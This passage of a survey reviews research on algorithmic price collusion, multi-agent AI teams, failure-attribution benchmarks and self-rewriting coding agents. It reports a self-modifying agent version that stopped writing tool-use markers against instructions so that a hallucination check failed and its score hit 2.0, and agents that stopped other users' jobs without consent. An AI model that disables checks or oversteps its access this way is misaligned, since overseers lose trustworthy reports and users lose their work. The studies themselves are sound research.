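new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [profit + δ × highest Q in the next situation]

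In the main experiment, the learning rate, α, is 0.15. The discount factor, δ, is 0.95, so later profits count slightly less. The programs pick prices at random at first, then do so less and less often. Calvano and colleagues ended a run once neither program's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 periods. Learning usually took hundreds of thousands of periods, and sometimes millions.

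Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could not communicate. Yet over 1,000 runs, their profits averaged 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Other learning rates and amounts of random exploration gave figures between 70% and 90%. The figure was 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

### The forced price cut

The programs may have kept prices above the competitive level because they failed to discover that undercutting is profitable. Alternatively, each may have learned to respond to a price cut with low prices of its own, which makes undercutting unprofitable. Calvano and colleagues call only the second case collusion, although some researchers apply the term to any price above the competitive level.

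To tell the two apart, Calvano and colleagues waited until learning had finished, then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. Both programs then followed their learned policies again. The table shows average prices for runs that had settled at 1.78, with a forced cut to 1.58. The profits are calculated from the demand formula.

| Period | Price of the program forced to cut | Rival's price | Profit of the program forced to cut |
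|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.32 |
| Forced cut | 1.58 | 1.78 | 0.35 |
| Next period | 1.55 | 1.54 | 0.25 |
| Usually 5–7 periods later | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.32 |

The cut raises profit by about 10% for one period, and then a short price war wipes out the gain. Over the long run, the forced program loses 3–4% of its discounted profit. The cut is unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. A replay that held the rival's later prices at 1.78 would have left out the price war and made the cut look profitable.

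An ordinary action-reward log of the finished market contains none of this. In almost two thirds of the runs, each program settled on one price permanently, so every line of the log is the same. A learned policy has 225 entries, one for each pair of previous prices, and this log shows only one of them. The response to a price of 1.58 is in another entry, which has no effect until somebody charges 1.58. The early part of the log contains many price cuts, but both programs were still learning then and often chose prices at random, so a low price after a cut could have been a response or chance.

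An investigator with level 3 records, which include policy snapshots, could look up the response to any price cut. The market has no randomness once learning stops, so the two policies and the demand formula are enough to calculate what would follow. The policies as a whole are harder to interpret. Calvano and colleagues had all of them and found that the entries differed greatly from run to run. Even when they averaged only over runs that ended at the same prices, the only pattern they recognised was a drop to lower prices after any departure from those prices.

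### Punishment or poor learning

Calvano and colleagues concluded that the price war is a punishment that keeps prices high. To support this, they removed the conditions punishment needs. Programs without memory cannot respond to a price cut, and their profits ended only slightly above what the coarse list of prices would produce anyway. When δ was 0.35, so that future losses counted for little, the profit gain fell to 16%.

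Other economists have found high prices where punishment can't be the reason. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, in *Artificial Intelligence and Pricing*, compared programs that learn only from the price they charged with programs that also calculate what other prices would have earned. When programs gave no weight to future profits, the first method could lead to prices near the monopoly level, while the second led to competitive prices. The prospect of a later price war could not have influenced these programs, so the difference must come from the learning rule. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied programs that operate batteries and argued that seemingly collusive decisions can result from imperfect exploration, without much sophistication.

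In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) object that Q-learning takes too long to reach collusive equilibria to be relevant to a firm, and that the experiments commit all competitors to the same algorithm. If prices change once an hour, a million periods take 114 years. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) partly answers the point about time by reporting that more advanced algorithms can learn collusive pricing much faster, with each program responding optimally to the other, though only in some runs.

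Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, accepted that programs sometimes reach high prices in markets where collusion is impossible. They called this spurious collusion and examined how the amount and type of exploration distinguish it from genuine collusion. They still classed their 2020 results as genuine, partly because of the forced price cuts.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, then trained 1,024 new pairs of programs in the same market, switched learning off and ran a wider set of tests. On a scale from 0 (competitive) to 1 (monopoly), the pairs' prices averaged 0.67. This corresponds to a profit gain of roughly 86%, in line with the 2020 result.

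| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Force one program to cut its price | The rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and prices returned to their old pattern in 1,006 |
| Force one program to raise its price | The rival cut its price in 960 pairs, and the same return followed |
| Pair programs from different runs | The price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13 |
| Add a scripted opponent that prices high until undercut, then low for ever | 77% of programs undercut it within four periods |
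| Calculate the most profitable policy against the existing partner | It would have earned 17.5% more on average |

Some of these results are compatible with punishment. A rule that punishes every departure from the usual price would also respond to a price rise. A policy that punishes might do badly when matched with a program from a pair that had settled on a different price, although programs from different pairs that had settled on the same price did just as badly together.

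The profit calculation is stronger evidence because it leaves each program with its own partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed that a one-period price cut loses money in 92% of pairs. But they also calculated the best plan over many periods, and in all but one of the 1,024 pairs, at least one program could have gained by following it. They infer that high prices last because the programs stopped exploring before they found such plans. Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov's *Collusion by mistake* similarly found in simulations that some algorithms that are more sophisticated exploit the seemingly collusive ones.

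This conflicts with the 2020 paper, in which both programs were already playing a best response in about half of the runs. Calvano and colleagues had written that even a very smart opponent could gain little. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe that the earlier calculation checked only single-step changes. But Calvano and colleagues describe it as a comparison with the best response to the rival's policy, so whether the objection is right depends on how their code made that comparison. Differences in training explain only part of the discrepancy, since five pairs trained until they met the 2020 stopping rule could still have earned 10.4% more on average.

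The two teams also interpret a shared finding in opposite ways. In 92% of the 2020 runs, prices returned to the same place from every possible starting point, and Calvano and colleagues took this as a sign of robust cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same in 89% of their pairs. They argue that the return after a price cut is weak evidence of punishment, because prices would have returned after any disturbance. When they filled the tables with random numbers, prices still returned in 70% of trials, but took 14 steps on average, compared with 5 for the trained pairs.

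Better logging would not end this dispute, because both teams already have every action, reward and policy. Running the newer profit calculation on the 2020 policies would probably settle whether undercutting is profitable, but not whether "punishment" is the right word for a response that makes a simple price cut unprofitable while leaving a carefully planned one profitable.

### Language models as sellers

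Researchers can list every entry of a Q-learning policy, but they can't do this for a language model. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pricing agents built on language models also reach prices above the competitive level, and that small changes in prompt wording can alter those prices substantially. An investigator would therefore need the exact prompts as well as the prices and profits. If they also had the conversation so far and the same model version, they could simulate a forced price cut by inserting a lower rival price and sampling many responses.

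Later work goes beyond a single price. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes experiments in which firms run by language models with persistent memory divided several markets among themselves, each specialising in certain products, without communicating directly. It also cites a 2026 study by Affonso, in which platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that exploit the biases of AI shopping agents. Consumers lost out even though nobody had agreed to coordinate. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) studies markets that mix different language models. Calvano and colleagues had left open the equivalent question about different learning programs.

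### Teams in which nobody tests the whole

A group of agents can behave differently from a single agent even if none of them learns while working. In earlier research published by Anthropic, teams of agents found more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause.

In one of their tasks, a single agent or a team writes a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program should catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it can't do both. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge costs $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, so the program must treat at least 27 patients to reach 95%, which brings the average to at least $1,445. In the team, a manager splits the work into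 eight modules, and eight coders write one each. All nine agents run on the same model.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that has to balance getting views against limiting misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A model's gap on one task was therefore a poor predictor of its gap on the other.

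Srinivasan and colleagues then changed how the teams worked, running each arrangement about 30 times with each model. On the sepsis task, the gap did not close when agents reviewed each other's code, even if the prompt told reviewers to look for safety problems, or when every coder was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program. Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked for most models. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. It also did best on the recommender, where the lead alone made little difference on average. In a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised the ethics scores of Opus 4.1 teams above those of a single agent.

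To study the mechanism, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read every agent's transcript. It recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that the program missed sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. The model had to quote the transcript to support each "yes". With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, meaning that agents keep to their own modules and leave problems with the whole program to someone else.

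Testing, noticing and fixing account for an estimated 84% of the gap between single agents and ordinary teams. Across all five models, single agents scored 0.241 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, and adjusting for the three behaviours reduced the difference to 0.039. The same adjustment removed 76% of the benefit of a safety lead but only 6% of the benefit of the safety document, which seems to work by making agents more cautious within their own modules.

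The evidence for the remedies is stronger than the evidence for the mechanism. Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the arrangements at random, so the effect of adding a safety lead is causal. They only observed which runs included testing and fixing, so, as they note, the 84% is not a causal estimate. On the recommender, the three behaviours accounted for 16% of the gap, and that share was not statistically significant. The model that marked the transcripts was also given each run's final score, which may have influenced its marks. The best support for diffusion of responsibility comes from changing the set-up. On the sepsis task, giving the job to one coder generally helped, but giving it to all eight did not, even though both prompts stressed safety.

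An action-reward log of a failed run would show eight finished modules and a low score. If the run failed because no agent ran a necessary test, the log would have no entry for that test. Srinivasan and colleagues could identify the missing test because they could compare the run with runs by single agents.

### Separate agents for separate users

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that work for different people and share something scarce: a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for software changes. They built 77 scenarios and tested up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen family. In each scenario, they compared a team with one agent per user to a single coordinator that served everyone, usually running each arrangement 20 times.

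Teams did worse than the coordinator in all four environments. With a shared computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value when they could message each other and 7% when they could not, compared with 64% for the coordinator. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%.

Agents built on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. The scores alone would not have revealed this. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so someone who looked only at rewards might have encouraged it.

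Paliskara and colleagues came closest to finding a cause with the group orders. In each scenario, one user makes a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish, and teams often failed to honour it. The message records seem to rule out a communication failure, because in 94–99% of completed runs the request had gone to the agent that placed the order. But the request was in that agent's context, the text the model reads before acting, in only 47–67% of completed runs. Agents often placed the order before a waiting message reached their context. They honoured the request 56–68% of the time when it was in context, and 19–36% when it was not.

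Those figures come from reading records, so they show only correlation. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed runs by Claude teams with different rules.

| Rule for the rerun | Opus 5: request honoured | Sonnet 5: request honoured |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead may place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No order until the agent has read its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |

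The jump in the last row is good evidence that premature ordering caused many of the failures. This conclusion depends on the unchanged reruns. Without them, the rule about a lead would seem to have repaired almost half of the failed Opus 5 runs, when it did no better than chance variation between runs.

Leads did help with the computing budget, where every version with a lead that Paliskara and colleagues tried beat the team without one. The clinic teams had a different problem. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams missed an urgent patient whose details had arrived over several calls, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end, but the agents tended to book a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Instructions that included a firm rule to book urgent patients the same day raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate across all clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%.

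The study shows only correlation for other behaviour. In the group orders, agents made unfounded claims about a person in 58% of Opus 5 team runs and 53% of Sonnet 5 team runs. Paliskara and colleagues do not conclude that these claims caused the failures. A language model identified the claims, and nobody compared its judgements with those of human readers.

### From simulated to deployed systems

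A simulation can show that a cause is possible, but not how often it operates in practice. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that companies widely use Q-learning to set prices. It also describes research in which collusion broke down when policies moved from their training environment to the market. High prices in a real market may therefore have none of the causes economists have debated. The team experiments have a similar limit because Srinivasan and colleagues deliberately chose conflicting goals, and Paliskara and colleagues made resources scarce. Their results measure how agents handle conflict, not how often it arises in ordinary work.

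The most informative tests are hard to run on live systems. Market data show only what one group of algorithms did, and a company can't take over a competitor's program to force a price cut. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could subpoena pricing algorithms and test them in a copy of the market. They would need the algorithms' preserved policies and a realistic copy. In a real market, a firm may not know that its rival's costs have fallen, so it can't tell whether the rival cut its price because of lower costs or to undercut it. Calvano and colleagues left such hidden cost changes out of their model.

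A test on a frozen policy also shows only how the agent behaves at the moment of freezing. When Calvano and colleagues gave their trained programs new partners and let them keep learning, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time. A regulator who tested the new pairs right after the switch would have found little sign of high prices. Test results could become outdated even faster for agents that rewrite their own code, but none of these simulations included such agents.

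Rerunning language-model teams also takes a lot of computing power. According to Paliskara and colleagues, running 74 of their scenarios once with Opus 5 teams processes about 3.4 billion tokens. Investigators of a real incident, such as the one involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in July 2026, start with a single history and can't safely repeat it on the same live systems.

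## Benchmarks: finding the decisive error in a full log

Investigators who can't restart a system have to find the cause of a failure by reading the log of the one run they have. Researchers call identifying the agent and step that caused a group of agents to fail "failure attribution". Since 2025 they have built benchmarks for it from failed runs in which people have marked the responsible agent and step. A method, usually a language model with instructions for reading logs, receives the log and has to name both. Agent accuracy is the share of runs in which it names the right agent, and step accuracy is the share in which it names the exact step.

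### The decisive error

Most later work uses the definition given by Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Take a failed run and replace one mistaken action with a correct one. Leave the earlier steps as they were and let the later steps adapt. If the run would now succeed, the mistake was a decisive error. A run can contain several, so the benchmark's answer is the earliest:

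decisive step = the smallest t such that the run failed but would have succeeded with step t corrected

This is an intervention, not a replay, because later steps may change. But the annotators only imagine the corrected run. They judge from the log whether it would have succeeded, which depends on how well they expect the later agents to behave. In the original wording, the later actions adjust "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, that makes the first mistake in every failed run decisive, even a harmless one, because flawless agents would complete the task once it was corrected. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead reruns the system from the corrected step. Since language models draw their outputs at random, the same correction could lead to success in one rerun and failure in the next.

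Even when people agree on the counterfactual, two steps can each qualify as the decisive error. Suppose a company asks a team of four agents how many customers cancelled in March. The file has 412 rows, but 12 are duplicates, so the right answer is 400.

| Step | Agent | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks the searcher for the March figure and tells the checker to look for duplicates |
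| 2 | Searcher | Counts the rows in the file and reports 412 |
| 3 | Checker | Approves 412 without opening the file |
| 4 | Writer | Answers 412 |

Correcting either the searcher's error at step 2 or the checker's at step 3 would have saved the run. Under the rule of taking the earliest decisive error, the fault is the searcher's. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) would give the same result, because it looks for the earliest step that introduced a relevant error nobody later repaired. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) would attribute the failure to the checker, because it looks for the point at which failure becomes inevitable and treats a mistake as recoverable while another agent still has the job of catching it. The choice of rule affects whether an engineer would change how the searcher counts or make the checker open the file.

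### Who&When

Who&When, a dataset published by Zhang, Yin and colleagues, contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. In 126 of the runs, a program called CaptainAgent assembled a team for each question, and these runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents, and have between 5 and 130 steps. Researchers call the first subset algorithm-generated and the second hand-crafted. The questions are everyday research tasks that require searching the web and using other tools.

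Three experts divided the logs between them. For each run they wrote down the agent, the step and the reason, and noted whether they were sure. They discussed the uncertain cases until all three agreed, then checked one another's labels. The work took 84 hours, or a little under half an hour per run. Annotators sometimes had to visit the same websites as the agent to check whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

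The first results were poor. With GPT-4o reading the logs, the best method for identifying the responsible agent showed the model the whole log at once and was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for identifying the decisive step showed the model one step at a time, stopped at the first mistake it reported, and was right 14.2% of the time. Random guessing finds the right step in 19% of the short runs and 4% of the long ones, and showing the model the whole log did worse than guessing on the short runs. The methods were more useful in aggregate, as all three that Zhang, Yin and colleagues tried correctly identified which of Magentic-One's agents caused the most failures. That helps an engineer decide which agent to improve, but it doesn't help an investigator explain a single incident.

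### Accuracy in late 2026

Newer methods give the model a procedure to follow. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, which starts at the wrong answer and works backwards through the steps whose information fed into it. A language model then goes through those steps in order and marks where an error entered, where agents passed it on and where they corrected it. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This leaves at most four candidates for the decisive error, and the model judges whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed.

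*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) also starts from the final result. It follows handoffs between agents through the log, as well as numbers, names or phrases that recur from one step to another. The model receives the steps linked in this way in detail, with cross-references in place of repeated text, and only an outline of the rest.

*StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) converts each step into a list of numbers and scores it with a small network trained on about 4,000 synthetic failures, without asking a language model to reason about the log. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, instead asked several recent models to identify the decisive error.

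| Source | Method and model | Hand-crafted runs: agent / step | Algorithm-generated runs: agent / step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | EMFA with GPT-4o | 74.1% / 32.8% | 66.7% / 50.0% |
| Luo and colleagues | CoLFA with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65.5% / 32.8% | 71.4% / 52.4% |
| Luo and colleagues | CoLFA with GLM-5.3-Flash | 62.1% / 29.3% | 68.3% / 54.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Direct question to Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.6% / 39.3% | 61.9% / 46.0% |
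| Zheng and colleagues | Direct question to Claude Opus 5 | 82.1% / 35.7% | 66.7% / 50.8% |
| Zhu and colleagues | StepFinder | step only: 23.0% | step only: 29.6% |

The best methods now find the exact step in about half of the short runs and a little over a third of the long ones. The rows are not strictly comparable, because CoLFA's model had the correct answer to each question and EMFA's did not. AI analysts who read the transcripts of a real incident usually don't have the correct answer either. The percentages for the Claude Opus models on hand-crafted runs are consistent with a test set of only 28 runs, in which each run changes the score by 3.6 points.

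A good procedure can make up for an older model. GPT-4o found 4–9% of the decisive steps in the hand-crafted runs when asked directly, and 33% with EMFA. Newer open models scored only 25–29% with EMFA, so a procedure developed with one model may not work as well with another.

StepFinder's scoring rule favours early steps, on the grounds that late anomalies are often consequences of early mistakes. Without that preference, accuracy falls by about three points on each subset. Part of its accuracy therefore comes from where errors usually occur, rather than from evidence in the run being examined. StepFinder may still be useful for drawing up a shortlist, since its three guesses included the right step in about 60% of the short runs and 30% of the long ones.

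### Longer logs

In 2025, all three original methods found almost no decisive steps in Who&When logs of more than about 90 steps. By contrast, EMFA's step accuracy is fairly steady across six length groups, although each group contains only 9 to 11 runs.

LongRCA is a much larger test, with 1,140 failed runs that average 156 steps and come from five sets of tasks, including software repair, travel planning and web browsing. In half of the runs, at least 48 steps follow the decisive error. In one travel-planning run, an agent treats the nightly price of lodging as the price for two nights. Later agents check the plan repeatedly and correct an arithmetic mistake in the budget for food and activities, but they never fix the lodging total.

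Zhang, Feng and colleagues ran five existing methods on both benchmarks with the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Step accuracy was 30–36% on Who&When and 3–13% on LongRCA. Their own method, RCTA, raises step accuracy on LongRCA to 24.1%. It summarises the log in segments, retrieves the original text of suspicious steps, and compares each step with the instruction the agent had received, to check whether the error was already in the instruction. RCTA names the right agent in 51.1% of runs, but always naming the role most often at fault in each set of tasks would score 40.3%.

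A stronger model helps a little. On a balanced subset of 200 runs, RCTA's step accuracy was 27.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 31.5% with Kimi K3, the best of five models. In November 2026, Luo and colleagues reported 23.6% for CoLFA on all 1,140 runs, using GLM-5.3-Flash. CoLFA beat every method they compared it with, but they did not include RCTA.

Log length only partly explains these low scores, because LongRCA's tasks and teams also differ from those in Who&When. Within LongRCA, all six methods did best on the shortest logs, but accuracy did not fall consistently as logs got longer. For example, RCTA's accuracy rose from 18.6% in the second-longest group to 23.6% in the longest. Accuracy also did not fall consistently as errors occurred further from the end of the run.

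The instructions to the model matter at least as much. When Luo and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash the whole log and used the original 2025 method, it found 1.4% of LongRCA's decisive steps. With the whole log and CoLFA's instructions, it found 17.9%. Selecting and organising the steps raised this to 21.8% and cut the text the model had to process by more than half. Most of the improvement therefore came from changing the instructions.

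### What a fuller record adds

Who&When records each agent's outputs but not its inputs. It omits the prompt, the part of the conversation the agent could see, and the information inserted by the surrounding software. In the cancellations example, such a log would show that the checker approved 412, but not whether the checker had received the planner's instruction about duplicates. Chen and colleagues reviewed the 184 cases and judged that in at least 21% of them, a developer could not reliably identify the cause from outputs alone.

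Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, fills this gap. It contains 220 failed runs from three systems: Captain-Agent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software. A program placed between the agents and the language model copied every request and reply without changing the agents. For each step, the record has the agent's name (which real logs do not always preserve), its complete input, its output and the raw results of any tools it used. For each run, it also has the task, the list of agents, their prompts and tools, and the system's design and code. This is roughly level 2 of the five levels of record, plus one snapshot of the pipeline from level 4. It contains no action probabilities or version history.

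Because every run has the full record, Chen and colleagues could remove parts of it and measure how much that hurt diagnosis of the same failures. GPT-4o read the records, could look up individual steps, and had the correct answer or the test results.

| Record available to the model | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Without the description of the task and system | 57% | 23% |
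| Without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The paper reports that the fullest record brings gains of 22% for agents and 76% for steps, but these figures are relative. Each measure rises by 12 or 13 percentage points, and the model still misses the right step in seven runs out of ten. This is still better evidence for richer logging than any comparison between benchmarks, because the runs, the labels and the model reading the logs stay the same. The inputs matter most for finding the step, because they show whether an agent reasoned badly or never received the facts.

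Early errors are hard to find even with the full record. In the Magentic-One runs, the model found 52% of the decisive steps that fell in the last third of a run but 8% of those in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that the effects of a poor plan appear only after later work has failed, while a late error tends to leave visible evidence nearby.

TraceElephant also lets a method rerun the system. Chen and colleagues had the model propose up to three candidate steps, altered the input at each one to steer the agent away from the suspected mistake, and watched the next three steps. Step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, a gain of about six runs out of 220. They stopped after three steps because weaknesses in the system's design often made a corrected run fail later anyway. The test therefore shows whether a correction improves the next few steps, not whether it would have rescued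 the run. The later failures also cast some doubt on the definition of a decisive error, since annotators may be assuming that a correction would have rescued a run when the real system would still have failed.

The gain from fuller records is compatible with CoLFA's success from showing the model less. A system can log every input and let the reader select the relevant steps once the failure is known, but the reader can't select inputs that the system never stored.

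### Inside the model that reads the log

A model reading a log may detect the decisive error and still give a wrong answer. Zheng and colleagues studied seven small open models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) reading Who&When logs. At each layer they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the layer's numerical activity at the end of a step to estimate whether that step is the decisive one.

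The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers in all 14 combinations of model and subset. On the algorithm-generated runs, the probes found 37–48% of the decisive steps, while the models found 11–24% when each was prompted in the way that worked best for it. On the hand-crafted runs, the probes found 18–29% and the models 4–18%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain usable information about the error that does not appear in their answers.

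Zheng and colleagues then tried to transfer information about the decisive step to the parts of the model that influence its answer. Attention heads are the components that determine which earlier parts of a text a model draws on at each point. Some heads concentrated on the decisive step just before the model answered, and others had the most influence on which step number it wrote. The researchers took a vote among the first group and added a signal for the winning step to the second. This "grafting" also gave higher step accuracy than any of the prompts in all 14 combinations, without using the correct label for that run.

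The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they learned from labelled examples and the prompted models did not. A probe may have learned what annotators tend to mark, much as StepFinder learned to favour early steps. The same applies to the vote, since Zheng and colleagues chose the heads by checking them against labels. The finding also may not hold for larger models. When asked directly, GPT-5.6 Terra found 52% of the decisive steps in the short runs, more than any of the small models' probes.

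Jin and colleagues found that the raw activity in a model's last layer barely separates the decisive step from the steps around it. This need not contradict the probe results, because two steps can look alike overall and still differ in one respect that a trained classifier can detect. Jin and colleagues got better results by selecting layers and training an additional network on 2,540 successful and failed runs. On Who&When, this approach beat the best competing method they tested by 5.7 points on the algorithm-generated runs and 9.2 on the hand-crafted ones. All these results concern the model that reads the log, not the activity inside the agents when they made their mistakes.

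### How far people agree

If people can't agree on the decisive step, a low score may reflect a doubtful label rather than a bad method. The evidence partly supports this objection. When two people independently annotated the same LongRCA run, they named the same role 66.1% of the time and the same step 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of the pairs, the steps they named were more than 20 apart. Chen and colleagues report first-round agreement of 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The three experts who labeled Who&When were unsure of 15–30% of their labels.

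Discussion and review improve the final labels. Zhang, Feng and colleagues had two experts settle disagreements and dropped 60 of 1,200 runs, including those that remained ambiguous. To test whether the choice of annotator affects the ranking of methods, they drew randomly from the annotators' original labels 10,000 times, and RCTA had the highest step accuracy every time. Comparisons between methods therefore seem sound, but an accuracy of 24% is harder to interpret when a second careful reader would often have chosen another step.

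Consensus can also hide real ambiguity. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a 2026 guide, notes that one trace may support several causal explanations, so readers can draw the wrong one even from a complete log. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats disagreement between annotators as information and offers a benchmark that keeps their perspectives. In the cancellations example, the most useful label would name both the searcher and the checker and give the reason for each.

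### Failed steps and changed policies

The agents in these benchmarks do not learn between steps. Their context grows during a run, but their models and standing instructions stay the same. CaptainAgent repeatedly revised its teams while working on a question, but Who&When keeps only the final team and its log. The dataset therefore leaves out those revisions, the only part of its agents' work that resembles self-modification.

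The benchmarks therefore test whether a reader can tell which step failed, not why a policy changed. In the data-preparation example, the cleaner came to prefer the median after Wednesday's run. Only a failed run can have a decisive error, and Wednesday's run had the best score so far, so it has none. Suppose an engineer removes the age rule on Friday, the cleaner fills the gaps with the median, and the company counts the score of 0.82 as a failure. A good method would identify the cleaner as the agent at fault and its choice of the median as the decisive error, since estimating the ages would have given 0.85. That answer is correct, but the cleaner chose the median because of Wednesday's reward, which Friday's log does not contain.

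One method does use what a model has learned. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the probability that a model gives to an action after reinforcement learning with the probability its earlier version gave. It proves that, for an optimally trained model, the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is proportional to how much better the action is than the model's average choice. On Who&When, the resulting scores locate the error almost as well as a method trained for the task. The method requires saved versions of the model, which belong to level 3, but it uses the change in the policy only to judge a step and does not explain the change. A benchmark for explanations of the change would need a sequence of runs with the agents' saved versions, and labels that can point to a reward or an edit in an earlier run.

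## Experiments with agents that rewrite themselves

Some self-modifying agents already leave a sequence of saved versions. These are usually kept as a lineage, a family tree that stores each version's parent and the change that produced it. A lineage belongs to level 4 of the five levels of record.

### A family tree of coding agents

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will help. In practice, such proofs are out of reach for most changes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model with fixed parameters and the Python code that sets its tools and way of working. Each round then goes as follows:

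1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions. A high score raises a version's chances and a large number of children lowers them, but every version keeps some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at benchmark tasks and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. On the main benchmark, the most promising children go on to 200.
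5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

The agents cannot change the archive or the rule for choosing parents.

The Darwin Gödel Machine used models from 2024 and early 2025, so its scores are out of date. Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks it solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Later systems can change more of themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine beyond coding and lets the agent edit the procedure that generates its edits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits this approach with gains across domains. Live-SWE-Agent and hyperagents need fuller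 lineages, because Live-SWE-Agent can go through several versions within one task and a hyperagent's lineage has to include which editing procedure produced each change.

The family tree from the 2025 run shows that the best agent in the run descends from two versions, created at rounds 4 and 56, that scored lower than their parents. In a log of scores alone, those two versions look like failures. The tree also shows that a large share of the later improvements build on version 24, which replaced a tool that could only overwrite whole files with one that swaps a specific piece of text.

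The contribution of a single edit is harder to measure. A parent and its child differ by one change, but most versions were tested on only 60 tasks, so each task is worth 1.7 points, and the model's outputs vary from run to run. Zhang and colleagues did test the process as a whole. When the original agent made all the edits, progress soon tapered off, and when the system kept only the latest version, one bad edit held back all later versions. To measure what version 24 contributed to the final agent, they would have needed a copy of that agent with every edit except that one, which might not run if later edits depend on the new tool.

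### A perfect score from a disabled check

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in the language model. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote a tool call and an invented result as ordinary text. It could write that all tests had passed when it had not run any. To detect this, the researchers made the agent's code write special markers whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating tool use. The highest possible score was 2.0.

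Version 96 scored 1.67. Its lineage had improved the records of tool use and tried ways to remove invented results from the output. Version 114 scored 2.0 after only two edits. It had stopped writing the markers, against its instructions, so the fault was still there but the check could no longer detect it.

Version 114 would have ranked first in a score log, and anyone choosing by score would have kept it. The lineage contains the lines of code the agent removed, so a reader can see that the score rose because the check had stopped working. The validator's age rule similarly raised the score by changing what the score measured.

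Someone still has to read and understand the change. The comments in version 114's code describe a switch to a structured format, which sounds like routine tidying. Either careless tidying or deliberate cheating could have produced those lines, and the lineage doesn't show which. The researchers hid the checking code from the agents during self-modification, and they report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the code was not hidden. This evidence from outside the lineage suggests that access to the check played a part in at least some cases.

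### Safety before and after self-change

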